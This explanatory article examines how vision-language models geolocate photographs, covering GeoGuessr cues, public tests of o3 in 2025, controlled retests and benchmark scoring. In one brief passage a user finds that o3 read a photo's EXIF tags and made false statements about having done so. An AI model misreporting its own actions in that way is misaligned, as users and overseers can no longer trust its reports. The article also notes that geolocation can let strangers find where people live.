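# Photo geolocation by vision-language models: memorised regional cues or visual reasoning

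## What a photograph reveals about where it was taken

Photo geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken from its contents alone. Journalists and investigators use it to check claims, and the practice is more than a century old. In *GeoRC*, a study that compared AI models with champion players of a geography game, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe how Frederick Cook offered a photograph in 1906 as proof that he had climbed Denali. Others later traced the picture to a different mountain. Computer scientists published a system called im2gps in 2008, and many purpose-built programs followed. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, now do about as well as those programs without any special training for the task, but there is disagreement about what they rely on to do it.

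The Swedish developer Anton Wallén released the game GeoGuessr in 2013. It places the player at a random spot in Google Street View, Google's archive of street-level panoramas, and the player marks a guess on a world map. Closer guesses earn more points, up to 5,000 a round. In the easier formats, the player can move along the road to look for signs. In the hardest, which players call NMPZ (no moving, panning or zooming), the player sees only one still image, much like a model given a single photograph. The game has had a world championship since 2023, and its players have written extensively about what to look for.

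### The kinds of cue

A cue is a visible feature that makes some locations more likely than others. Talreja and colleagues had three top players, including the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, explain in writing how they located 500 Street View scenes. The players cited infrastructure most often, then vegetation and architecture.

Road lines follow national rules. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's manual on signs and markings, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), prescribes yellow for lines between opposing traffic and white for lines between lanes that run the same way. Most of the Americas also use yellow centre lines, while most of Europe uses white. Norway uses yellow, so a yellow centre line points towards the Americas but does not rule out Norway. The date of the photograph also matters, because the American manual made yellow compulsory for every centre line only in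 1971. An ordinary two-lane American road in 1965 would probably have had a white centre line.

GeoGuessr players call the small marker posts beside a road bollards. Most countries that use them have their own design, but the differences can be tiny. According to Plonk It's *Beginner's Guide to Geoguessr*, a manual for players, Germany and Spain both have white, wedge-shaped posts with a long reflector on the front and two round ones on the back, but Spain's can be identified by their yellow front reflector.

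Some utility poles are nearly enough on their own to identify a region. The Stobie pole, two steel beams with a slab of concrete between them, stands all over South Australia and in only a few other parts of the country. An Adelaide engineer designed it in the 1920s as a substitute for termite-proof timber. Most poles are less distinctive. Plonk It describes a concrete pole with five long, thin holes as typical of Romania, but GeoTips, another site for players, notes that hollowed concrete poles also occur in Hungary, France and Poland, and that a yellow marking on the side distinguishes the Romanian ones.

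Number plates help even when they are illegible, because their colour and shape are visible from a distance. According to Plonk It, Colombia is the only Latin American country with yellow plates on private cars. The language on signs can identify a region as well as a country. Some signs in northern Norway are in both Sami and Norwegian, so recognising Sami on a Norwegian sign roughly places the photograph in the north.

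Plants and soil change gradually, regardless of borders. Plonk It lists the açai palm as a sign of the Brazilian state of Pará, with the warning that it grows throughout the Amazon rainforest. The same guide lists red earth as a sign of Brazil, whereas the instructions that Talreja and colleagues gave their players associate dark red-orange soil with Western Australia. Soil colour is therefore a weak cue that shifts the odds only a little.

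Architectural clues to location range from vague to very exact. A trullo, a stone building with a cone-shaped roof, shows that the photo was taken in a small part of Apulia in southern Italy. But people also build in the styles of other countries, and new housing often looks nothing like traditional local buildings.

The claims about road lines are more reliable because published regulations support them, while the claims about bollards, plates and palms come from what players have seen in the game.

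Some cues come from how the image was made rather than from the place itself. Google has used several cameras and cars for Street View over the years, and the traces they leave in the images differ by country. A competitive player quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025) can recognise India from the image quality alone, and Senegal, Montenegro and Albania from rifts in the sky caused by faulty stitching. A model that had learned such traces would do better on Street View images than on holiday snapshots, for reasons that have little to do with geography.

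### The stages of locating a photo

Most vision-language models have two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. The language model takes in those numbers with the user's question and produces the answer piece by piece. Developers train such a model on huge collections of images and text. What it learns about Norwegian road paint, for example, is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and isn't stored in a separate file that anyone could inspect.

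To locate a photograph from its cues, a model has to perceive a cue, know which regions have it, combine it with other cues, and check the resulting guess against the picture. Talreja and colleagues collected errors from models released in 2024 and 2025, and their examples include a failure at each stage. They chose the examples by hand, so the examples show that these errors happen, but not how often.

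Players use details that occupy very few pixels. In one scene, an expert saw yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge, a pattern found in Panama. In another, snow poles far down the road and faint long dashes at its edge indicated Norway. None of the models, including the strongest commercial ones, mentioned these details. Talreja and colleagues suspect that the encoder loses them when it shrinks the image. When they reduced one picture from 2880 × 1546 pixels to 256 × 256, the guess of Google's Gemma 3 changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine, although human experts could still make out the evidence. Models also report things that are absent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a field in India, identified a factory on the horizon as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt.

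Shown a roadside in Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out a white bollard with an orange reflector but wrongly identified it as the standard German design. The model may never have learned how Czech posts differ from German ones, or it may have learned the difference but been unable to see it at that size. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from telling them apart.

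GPT-5 mistook an Indonesian scene for the Philippines based on banana plants, simple overhead wiring and piled limestone. All three fit the Philippines but could just as easily appear in a neighbouring tropical country, so even together they should have left the answer open. Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, cited even less specific clues, a blue sky and a well-kept road, as evidence for the Australian state of Victoria.

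GPT-5 placed a Swiss scene in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region of France, citing mountains and a sign in French. Part of Switzerland is also mountainous and French-speaking, so a check for other places that fit the picture should have turned it up. Talreja and colleagues observe that the models' written explanations tend to start with a conclusion and then justify it, whereas human experts consider several countries and rule them out one by one.

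### The task as a formula

Probability theory offers a compact way to write all this down:

P(place | cues) ∝ P(place) × P(cue 1 | place) × P(cue 2 | place) × … × P(cue n | place)

The left-hand side is the probability of a place, given the cues in the picture. P(place), the prior, is the probability of that place before anyone has looked at the picture. In GeoGuessr, the prior depends on where Google's cars have driven, so a country without coverage starts close to zero however well the scenery fits. Each remaining term is a likelihood, the probability of seeing that cue in a picture from that place. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each candidate place by the sum over all candidates gives the actual probabilities.

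When only two places are in contention, the common divisor cancels:

P(A | cues) / P(B | cues) = P(A) / P(B) × P(cue 1 | A) / P(cue 1 | B) × … × P(cue n | A) / P(cue n | B)

Each cue contributes a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the cue is in one region than in the alternative. A decisive cue nearly settles the location by itself because it has a very large ratio against every other region. Weak cues have ratios near one, so several must favour the same region to change the odds much. The ratio for a blue sky is so close to one that Llama's remark about Victoria provides almost no evidence.

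In this formula, cue knowledge is a table of likelihoods, with a row for every cue and a column for every region. Reasoning is the process of finding the cues in the picture, looking up their rows and combining them. The formula describes how a good guesser's confidence should behave and does not assume that a model literally multiplies these numbers. It also separates stored knowledge from the reasoning that uses it.

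The product assumes that cues are independent once the place is fixed, but they often aren't. Norwegian roads narrower than six metres have no centre line and broken edge lines. These two features have a single cause, so a player who knows the rule treats them as one cue. If such roads made up a tenth of all Norwegian pictures, both features would appear together in about a tenth of the pictures, but the product of their separate probabilities would be one in a hundred. This error makes Norway seem too unlikely when compared with a country where the two features are unconnected. It makes Norway seem too likely when compared with a country that follows the same practice on fewer of its roads, because the formula counts one piece of evidence twice.

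### Three explanations of the models' accuracy

The simplest explanation is that a model locates photographs well because it has learned a great deal of **cue knowledge** in training, meaning stored associations between particular cues and particular regions. A GeoGuessr champion builds up similar knowledge over years of study. Many cues are arbitrary conventions, which supports this explanation because the regions they belong to have to be learned and cannot be worked out by reasoning. For example, one of the experts' rules is that short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap occur in Austria and the former Yugoslavia.

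**Visual reasoning** means using general steps that apply to any scene: noticing features, combining them, and checking a guess against the picture. Some inferences about location need little else. If the sun is clearly in the south, for example, the camera is in the northern hemisphere. This rule can fail in the tropics in summer, but it follows from basic astronomy and requires no list of countries. Similarly, a model that understands which climates suit cacti, and why, has less need to memorise every region that has them. On this view, the models' skill at geolocation is mostly their general skill at interpreting pictures.

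**Appearance recognition** means matching the whole look of an image to a place without using cues that anyone could name. It assigns a probability to each place directly from the picture, without multiplying likelihoods. Plonk It describes players saying that a round with no concrete clue "just looks like" somewhere, a feel that comes from having seen a lot of roads. Plonk It also argues that such a landscape breaks down into smaller pieces that one can learn to look for, which would turn recognition back into cue knowledge. The border between the two therefore depends partly on how much of the look someone has put into words.

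A single guess can involve all three, and a table is useless without a procedure for consulting it. The disagreement is about which of them limits accuracy, meaning which would change the results most if a developer improved or removed it.

Talreja and colleagues scored each model's stated reasons from 0 to 100 for agreement with experts' reasons. The experts agreed with one another at about 57. Llama 3.2 scored 24, although it named the right country in 58 per cent of the scenes. As a control, a language model that was given the country and city but no image made up clues, and these scored 18. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1 gave the reasons closest to the experts', scoring 44, and found the right country in 78 per cent of scenes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40 for its reasons but found the right country in 90 per cent. A small language model did the grading, and its scores track those of human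 graders only moderately well (a correlation of 0.69), so a gap of four points means little. The result for Llama is harder to dismiss, because it used something in the image to identify the country and its written explanation mostly failed to convey what. This is equally consistent with appearance recognition and with cue knowledge that the model uses but cannot put into words.

Reading a place name off a sign doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. A legible town name is a decisive cue, and knowing where the town is depends on a stored association, but one found in an atlas rather than one about regional details such as bollards. Reading the letters is a general visual skill, also used for menus and receipts. A single object can provide both kinds of evidence. The yellow marker on a Romanian utility pole identifies the country by its colour and, according to GeoTips, often has the town's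 name written on it. A model may therefore score well on photographs full of signs mainly by reading them.

The distinction matters in practice because geolocation is a privacy risk, as Talreja and colleagues acknowledge. A stranger with a snapshot may be able to find out where somebody lives, so a developer might want a model without the ability. If the accuracy rests on cue knowledge, and the weights hold that knowledge separately enough from the skills that use it, the developer could in principle remove only the knowledge and keep a model that can describe a bollard but not identify its country. If the accuracy rests on visual reasoning, removing the ability would also impair chart reading and diagram checking, which use the same steps. If it rests on appearance recognition, the developer would have no list of cues to delete. A town name on a sign would still reveal the location to any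 model that can read and has learned where towns are.

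## The public demonstrations of 2025 and their retests

OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. Before answering, o3 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, during which it can run code on an uploaded picture and search the web. About two weeks after the release, users noticed that it could often locate an ordinary snapshot, and several of them published their trials. Earlier models could also locate photos. In February, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had reported tests of general-purpose models on single Street View images in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities*. Many of the models had a median error below 300 km, meaning that half of each model's guesses fell within that distance of the true location. The users' trials were much smaller, but they let readers examine single cases closely, with the model's reasoning next to its answer.

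### The beach photo and the long prompt

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, gave o3 a nondescript photo of a beach, and it correctly identified Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The blogger Scott Alexander retells the episode in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* and finds o3's explanation unconvincing. o3 cited tan sand, medium surf, a sparse dune, an American-style kite and the thick grey sky of a Californian winter. Those details favour California over Portugal, for example, but they fit a great many Californian beaches. Nearly all of them are about as likely at the next beach up the coast as at Marina, so o3 either got lucky or relied on something it did not list.

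James Hays, a computer scientist who co-developed im2gps, thinks models often leave out the real reasons for their answers. In a Georgia Tech article (2026), he discusses a picture from Italy and argues that the models recognise the country implicitly, for many reasons at once, and then look for supporting evidence. He asks why the details they invent so often agree with the correct answer. A model that reasoned from an imaginary detail should be wrong more often. If Hays is right, o3's written reasoning can't show whether the model used cue knowledge, visual reasoning or appearance recognition.

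Many people who saw Piper's result suspected a trick. Photo files often contain EXIF data, hidden tags that can include GPS coordinates. ChatGPT, which most people use to access o3, can also remember earlier conversations, and a user's internet address reveals their rough location.

Piper credited part of the result to her very long prompt. Under its instructions, the model must first list up to ten observations without interpreting them, then consider climate, landforms, buildings, infrastructure and light separately. It must then list five candidate regions, with the first and last at least 160 km apart, choose a leading candidate and a rival, and state what would disprove the leading one. Before giving a final answer, it must look for neighbouring regions with the same features. The prompt contains hardly any facts about particular regions, so it amounts to a written procedure for visual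 reasoning.

One of its steps estimates latitude from a shadow:

θ ≈ arctan(H / S)

latitude ≈ 90° − θ + δ

H is the height of an object, S is the length of its shadow, and θ is the angle of the sun above the horizon. The declination δ is the latitude at which the sun stands overhead on that date. A one-metre post with a one-metre shadow gives θ = 45°, and at an equinox, when δ is zero, the latitude is 45°. The formula works only around local noon, a condition missing from the prompt. In the morning or evening the sun is lower, so the calculated latitude for a camera in Europe is too far north.

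Some commentators considered the prompt essential. Romero (2025), in *OpenAI o3’s GeoGuessr Skills Reveal Something Deeply Unsettling About AI*, wrote that o3 does not play nearly as well without it, though he acknowledged that he might be overestimating its effect.

### Twenty-five crops of one photograph

In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Simon Willison (2025) describes giving o3 a photo taken from an outside bar near his home in El Granada, a small Californian town. The photo showed a bit of road, an anonymous house and some hills. The model ran for almost seven minutes, and its output began with a statement that it could not see images. It then described the scene, wrote code to crop and enlarge the area around a car's number plate, and judged the plate to be Californian. Its answer also cited poppies, an olive tree, pastel cottages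 and green coastal hills. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its second was Half Moon Bay–El Granada, which was correct.

o3 suggested Cambria or Morro Bay in its first description of the scene, before it enlarged anything, and after some 25 crops its leading guess was still Cambria. The cropping looks like visual reasoning assisted by cue knowledge, and the number plate is a good cue for the state. It may have made the state more certain, but it did not improve the choice of town. Willison suspected that enlarging a plate does help, because the model probably processes the whole image at low resolution, but he found 25 crops "a little performative". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no zoom tool, described the same place as a small to mid-sized Californian coastal town. Measuring the value of such a tool requires testing one model with and without it, which researchers have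 since done.

The correct second guess is weaker evidence than it seems. Willison had switched off ChatGPT's memory, but he later found that o3 had access to his rough location, Half Moon Bay. He then tried photographs from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from his home, with the metadata removed, and o3 still gave convincing answers. Another user found that o3 had read a file's EXIF tags and made false statements about doing so.

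### Alexander's pictures

Alexander took more precautions. He used one Street View image and old photographs of his own that were not available online. To clear the metadata, he pasted a screenshot of each picture into a drawing program and saved it again. He also flipped every picture horizontally to make it harder to match with Street View. Only one came from within a thousand miles of where he was at the time. He gave o3 Piper's prompt with five pictures, then added a sixth.

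| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado, the right region; about 110 miles off when he asked for a point |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| A college dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
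| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi, India |
| The house behind that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

o3's stated reasons for its guess about the plain were the grass, the colour of the sky and the scarcity of truly flat land. Alexander thought it reached the Llano Estacado too quickly for so little evidence. One would expect that speed if o3 recognised the look of the region. Flipping the picture does little to rule this out, because a mirror image keeps the colour and texture of the grass and sky. But the Llano Estacado is about 300 miles long and named for its plains, so someone thinking through very flat places might also have guessed it.

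The river is the best example of cue knowledge. o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth, because dams upstream now trap silt and have turned the lower river from brown towards blue-green. The photograph was taken in 2008. When Alexander reran the test and supplied the year, o3 ranked the Mekong first, although it chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, far downstream in Cambodia. Knowing about the colour change had led o3 to rank the correct river too low, and supplying the date would be expected to correct this, but a single rerun is weak evidence because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

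o3 correctly placed the dorm room photo on an American campus between about 2000 and 2007, relying on the laptop, the clutter and the graininess of the image. Alexander had taken it around 2005. This general reasoning about objects narrowed down the kind of place and the period but did not find the location. The mistake about the house does not favour any of the explanations. Alexander looked up the Richfield street that o3 had named and found it uncannily similar to his old neighbourhood, so the photo may not have contained enough detail to tell the two apart.

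If the plain and the Nepalese trail count as successes, o3 located two of the original five pictures. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. Alexander also chose the pictures to be hard in different ways, so they do not represent photographs in general. A larger set of similar pictures would narrow the range but would not show how o3 locates them. Each photograph presents its grass, sky and terrain together, and all three explanations predict that o3 will sometimes be right. Distinguishing between the explanations requires changing one feature, such as the flag in the Nepalese picture, and leaving the rest alone.

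### Patterson's five-round match

Sam Patterson is a GeoGuessr player in Master I, the second-highest division. He has trained with a deck of flashcards that, according to Willison, holds hundreds of entries on road lines, poles, bollards and plates. He lost narrowly to o3 over five rounds. Willison notes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 was closer in only two rounds but had the higher total score.

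The scoring makes that possible. *GeoGuessBench*, an online test of AI models, gives the game's formula as

points = 5,000 × e^(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the distance between the guess and the truth in kilometres. For close guesses, each extra kilometre costs a little over three points. A player who is 30 km further off in three rounds therefore loses about 300 points, and can win them all back by being 100 km closer in one other round. A narrow lead after five rounds is weak evidence that either side is better. Patterson based his own verdict, that o3 plays at about his level, on roughly 20 rounds.

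He also tested whether o3 was relying on metadata by writing false GPS coordinates into the files and reminding it to read them. In one round the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, and o3 replied that this was obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee country in the picture. So metadata does not explain its success in the match. Checking the coordinates against the picture is a form of visual reasoning, but o3 could do it only because it already knew what Andean coffee country looks like.

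Web search, which GeoGuessr's rules forbid, was a more serious complication. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson's view that search probably mattered in the Austrian round, where o3 looked up a website that named the town. Patterson later repeated the two rounds in which o3 had searched, this time without search, and reported nearly identical guesses.

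Alexander objected instead that the pictures were too easy. With no training, he often came within 10 to 50 miles of the right spot. About half the pictures contained place names, including a sign welcoming drivers to Puerto Parra. In those, both sides could find the right area by reading, so the result depended on who clicked nearer to the exact location.

Patterson thought that o3 wasted effort by cropping the same areas repeatedly and getting distracted by advertisements several times. But most of what it wrote about signs and road lines was accurate, and he concluded that its guesses came from that information. This accuracy is also consistent with Hays's account, because a model that recognises a place first will still find some real evidence for it afterwards.

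### The failures, and the rule about tourist spots

Alexander's readers ran their own tests, and he collected the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader, writing as Disordered Fermion, removed the metadata from ten of his own photographs and gave them to o3 with Piper's prompt. It correctly identified a beach resort in Costa Rica and a state park in Maryland, placed a Jerusalem photograph to within a kilometre, and mistook one old Detroit car factory for another 3 km away. But it placed a photograph from central Illinois in Japan, one from Buffalo in South Wales, and one of a New Jersey theme park in southern California. The median error works out to about 255 km, with errors ranging from zero to 10,500 km.

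Another reader tested o3 on mountains in Kyrgyzstan. It guessed Colorado, and when he told it to try again, none of its suggestions was in Central Asia. A third reader used unpublished street pictures from Siberia. Unless a picture contained a Russian inscription or a flag, o3 didn't always get the country right, and when it did, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off.

o3 showed a different weakness on a picture of a French town square. It quickly identified the country from car models and barely visible street lines. A shop's name appeared twice in the picture, with different letters hidden each time, and a person would have combined the two at once. o3 spent more than five minutes on the name, and over 15 minutes on the whole picture, before it found the exact place. It had plenty of cue knowledge, but an elementary piece of visual reasoning slowed it down.

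Disordered Fermion noticed that o3 had done best on tourist destinations, which people photograph a lot. Alexander adopted this as the best rule of thumb he had found. Piper's beach and Alexander's Nepalese trail are popular with visitors, unlike his Michigan house and the Siberian streets.

The rule fits appearance recognition well, because a model trained on thousands of pictures of a place could have learned what it looks like. It also fits cue knowledge, since people write more about the details of popular places. Visual reasoning alone doesn't predict it, because the position of the sun or the effect of climate on plants is no easier to interpret at a resort than on a suburban street. But tourist spots tend to have unusual scenery, which would help any method. The rule is also based on only a few dozen pictures that people chose themselves, and they noticed the pattern only after seeing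 the results.

A model can score higher by guessing popular places, without recognising them. A reader called Rappatoni argued that the Nepalese picture was easier than it looked, because anyone who plants a strange flag among high rocks and photographs it is quite likely to be near Everest. In the formula for combining cues, this popularity belongs to the prior. Alexander doubted the argument and tried more of his mountain photographs. o3 correctly identified the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It placed a close-up from Mount Olympus in Greece on a limestone trail in the American Midwest, and when he showed it the full picture, it guessed Mont Ventoux in France, with Olympus third. Fuji attracts more tourists than Olympus, so the results fit Rappatoni's argument, but they do not show whether o3 recognised Fuji's slopes or just guesses Fuji often.

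Another test came closer to separating memorised cues from visual reasoning. A reader gave o3 a view of Tianducheng, a Chinese housing development built to imitate Paris, and o3 identified it. A model that relied on a rough overall impression, or on how often people photograph each place, should have answered Paris. To identify Tianducheng, o3 may have used Chinese details in the image, or it may have memorised the look of the development itself, which is famous for being a copy.

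The computer scientist Daniel Kang suggested that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr. Such tasks are convenient for training because photographs with known coordinates are plentiful and a program can check each answer. The training would reward any cue that works, whether bollards or the overall look of a scene. Alexander found the idea plausible but pointed out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which he expected to have had less of this training, did almost as well as the reasoning models on the DeepGuessr benchmark.

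He also mentioned GeoBench, where the best models roughly matched human professionals and Google's Gemini was ahead of o3. Small samples were a problem there too. According to Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page, the testers evaluated some of the more expensive models on as few as 20 images.

### A controlled test of the prompt

Nobody had properly checked whether Piper's prompt made a difference until 2026, when the software engineer Sean Goedecke did so in about six hours for about $15. Goedecke explains in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* that Piper had built the prompt by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the error, then adding the answer. Goedecke distrusted this method because models readily give made-up accounts of their own reasoning and tend to agree that any change has helped.

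He collected 200 publicly available pictures from Wikimedia Commons, Geograph Britain and Ireland, and the nature site iNaturalist. Most were outdoor scenes, and twelve were indoors. He ran o3 on all of them, once with a plain prompt and once with Piper's, and then ran two newer OpenAI models with the plain prompt.

| Model and prompt | Median error | Mean error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
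|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83.2 km | 440.7 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102.3 km | 481.9 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163.3 km | 638.9 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 156.5 km | 645.9 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

The last three columns count pictures out of 200. With the plain prompt, o3 placed ten more pictures within 100 km than with Piper's long one. Two independent runs would typically differ by about that much by chance, so the figures do not show that the long prompt did harm, but they make a large benefit unlikely. People who tried it in 2025 credited it for o3's good answers, but o3 would have given similar answers without it.

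If o3's accuracy had depended mainly on following a sound procedure, the long prompt's detailed procedure should have helped. It didn't, which counts somewhat against visual reasoning as the limiting factor. But o3 spent only about one second longer reasoning on average with the long prompt, so its reasoning may hardly have changed, and it may already have been following most of the steps unprompted. Varying the reasoning effort directly is a better test, and controlled experiments have done this.

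### Why newer models did worse

The bottom two rows of the table are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are newer and generally more capable than o3, and GPT-5.5 built most of Goedecke's test, yet their median errors were almost twice as large as o3's. With the plain prompt, o3 placed 32 more pictures within 100 km than GPT-5.5 did, more than three times the difference that chance would typically produce. A sample of 200 pictures is large enough to detect a gap of that size but not to measure it precisely.

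Geolocation got worse while reasoning improved, which suggests that it depends mostly on something more specific than general reasoning, something a developer can lose between models without intending to. That could be knowledge of regional cues, familiarity with how places look, or sharper vision. Kang's theory would also explain the drop, if OpenAI trained o3 on location tasks and gave its successors fewer of them.

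Goedecke does not state the reasoning effort for any of the runs. If the newer models were on a low setting, part of the gap may reflect less reasoning about each picture rather than less knowledge. Romero quotes the blogger Gwern Branwen's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, so a poor guess from GPT-5.5 doesn't show that the information is gone from its weights.

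The pictures were also public, so the models may have seen them in training together with their locations. Goedecke replied that the models would have scored higher if they had memorised the pictures, and that the comparison between models is useful in any case. His first point rules out memorisation of the whole set, but the models could still have memorised some of the pictures. His second point holds only if the models had similar exposure to the pictures. If o3's training included more of these sites, the gap between the models would partly measure memory of particular photographs.

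Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, largely avoided this problem by testing models on its staff's own holiday photos. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that o4-mini-high, a smaller relative of o3 on a high reasoning setting, was the clear winner in June 2025. Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with GPT-5, leaving out the five photos it had since published, and found it considerably worse. GPT-5's "Thinking" mode placed a city street in the wrong country, whereas o4-mini-high had named the street. On five of the hardest photos, GPT-5 Pro was no more accurate than o4-mini-high. Low reasoning effort is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5's decline, although the two models in Goedecke's test came later.

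*GeoGuessBench* shows the same drop on Street View images. Out of 5,000 points, o3 averaged 4,671 and GPT-5.2 averaged 4,036, below the older GPT-4o's 4,275. The decline was not general, since Google's models improved over a similar period, from 4,514 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4,771 for Gemini 3 Pro. The averages exclude replies that the test's software could not read, and reasoning models such as o3 produced more of those. This may inflate o3's average, but the excluded replies would have to include many bad guesses to account for a difference of over 600 points.

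A later and much larger test found big differences between Anthropic's models. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published in September, used 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos and allowed no search, metadata or other tools. The median error was 37.0 km for Claude Mythos Preview, 47.2 km for Mythos 5, 181 km for Opus 5 and 384 km for Sonnet 5. These figures can't be compared directly with o3's 83.2 km because Goedecke used different photos. A further set of photos from after the models' training gave similar results, so it is unlikely that the models had merely memorised the photos.

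Anthropic attributes the jump from Opus to Mythos to better vision and better knowledge of the world, and gives the example of a pub called the Stag's Head. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both linked the name to a more famous pub in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, while Opus's reasoning became confused and it answered Melbourne. Mythos 5 combined its knowledge of the world with other clues in the picture and correctly answered Cape Town. Anthropic picked this single example, but in it the weaker models evidently read the name and mistook the pub for a different Stag's Head.

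The Chinese model Kimi K3 had almost the same median error as Sonnet 5, at 385 km, but placed 16.7 per cent of the pictures within a kilometre, against Sonnet's 9.9 per cent. Locating an exact spot and identifying the general region therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. A model could improve at the first by reading more signs or recognising more individual places, but neither would help much on an empty road.

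## What the geolocation benchmarks measure

Geolocation benchmarks are fixed sets of test pictures with rules for scoring the answers. A model's rank depends on both the pictures and the scoring rule. Two models often score the same on one measure but differently on another, as Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 did.

### Measuring by distance

Most benchmarks require a latitude and a longitude. The error is then the great-circle distance, the length of the shortest path over the earth's surface from the guess to the true location. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, calculate it with the haversine formula for their benchmark, IMAGEO-Bench:

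d = 2r × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ / 2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ / 2) )

Here r is the earth's radius, 6,371 km, φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the guess and the true location, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The cosines account for meridians converging towards the poles. One degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator but about 56 km at the latitude of Oslo.

On IMAGEO-Bench's street scenes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, had a median error of 4.2 km and a mean error of 216 km. A few very bad guesses can cause such a gap. If 2 per cent of guesses are 10,000 km off, they add 200 km to the mean and barely change the median. The median can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that located 51 per cent of the pictures perfectly and guessed at random on the rest would have a median error of zero.

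Researchers therefore also report accuracy within k km, the share of guesses within a chosen distance of the true location. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the standard thresholds: 1 km for the street, 25 km for the city, 200 km for the region, 750 km for the country and 2,500 km for the continent. These labels are loose because countries differ in size. Prague is about 600 km from Luxembourg, so guessing Prague for a photo from Luxembourg would count as correct at the "country" level, while a guess 2,000 km off in Brazil can be in the right country and still count as wrong.

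GeoGuessr's points fall quickly at first as distance grows, then level off. A guess 2,500 km from the truth earns about 940 of the 5,000 points, and one 10,000 km away earns about 6. The second guess adds four times as much to the total distance error but loses only about a quarter more points.

### Measuring by name

Country and city accuracy compare place names rather than distances. Country accuracy can therefore count a guess at the opposite end of Russia as right and a guess one kilometre over a border as wrong. City accuracy is stricter than it seems, because a guess a few kilometres away may well fall in a neighbouring suburb with its own name. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city in only 44.1 per cent of the street scenes, although half of its guesses were within 4.2 km.

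Country accuracy and distance error can rank models differently. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on street-level views of large cities. Given a single view, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 94.3 per cent of the time and the newer Gemini 3 Flash 80.1 per cent. But Gemini 3 Flash did better at all five distance thresholds, placing 15.0 per cent of views within a kilometre, against 11.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since its coordinates were more accurate, its lower country score probably has more to do with how it wrote the country names than with where it placed the views.

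Scoring by distance also rewards cautious guessing. On IMAGEO-Bench's photos of places in the United States, most models' guesses cluster near the middle of the country's range of longitudes. Li and colleagues suggest that models do this when they see no clear cue, because vegetation and climate reveal more about latitude than longitude. Guessing Kansas limits the possible distance error, but the state is wrong unless the photo was taken there.

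### When a model gives no answer

Some large score differences between models have little to do with geography. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the similarly named *GeoGuessBench*, tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View where a model can turn, zoom and move along the road. It uses GeoGuessr's points, and a model that gives no location scores zero. On 80 locations the researchers picked themselves, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points because it often gave no location. In the rounds it answered, it averaged 4,324, more than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered every round.

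GPT-5.2 may have answered only the easier rounds, so it isn't necessarily the better guesser. It scored zero only when it declined to answer, which the instructions allowed, although any guess would have earned some points. It also scored far higher on *GeoGuessBench*, which leaves out unreadable replies.

Missing answers may also explain why two papers report conflicting results for Gemini 3 Flash on Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 Flickr photos. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model placed 51.2 per cent of the photos within 25 km of their true location. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20.7 per cent within 25 km and only 29.2 per cent within 2,000 km. A model that can find the city for a fifth of the photos is unlikely to miss by more than 2,000 km on most of the others, so it probably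 returned no usable answer for many of them.

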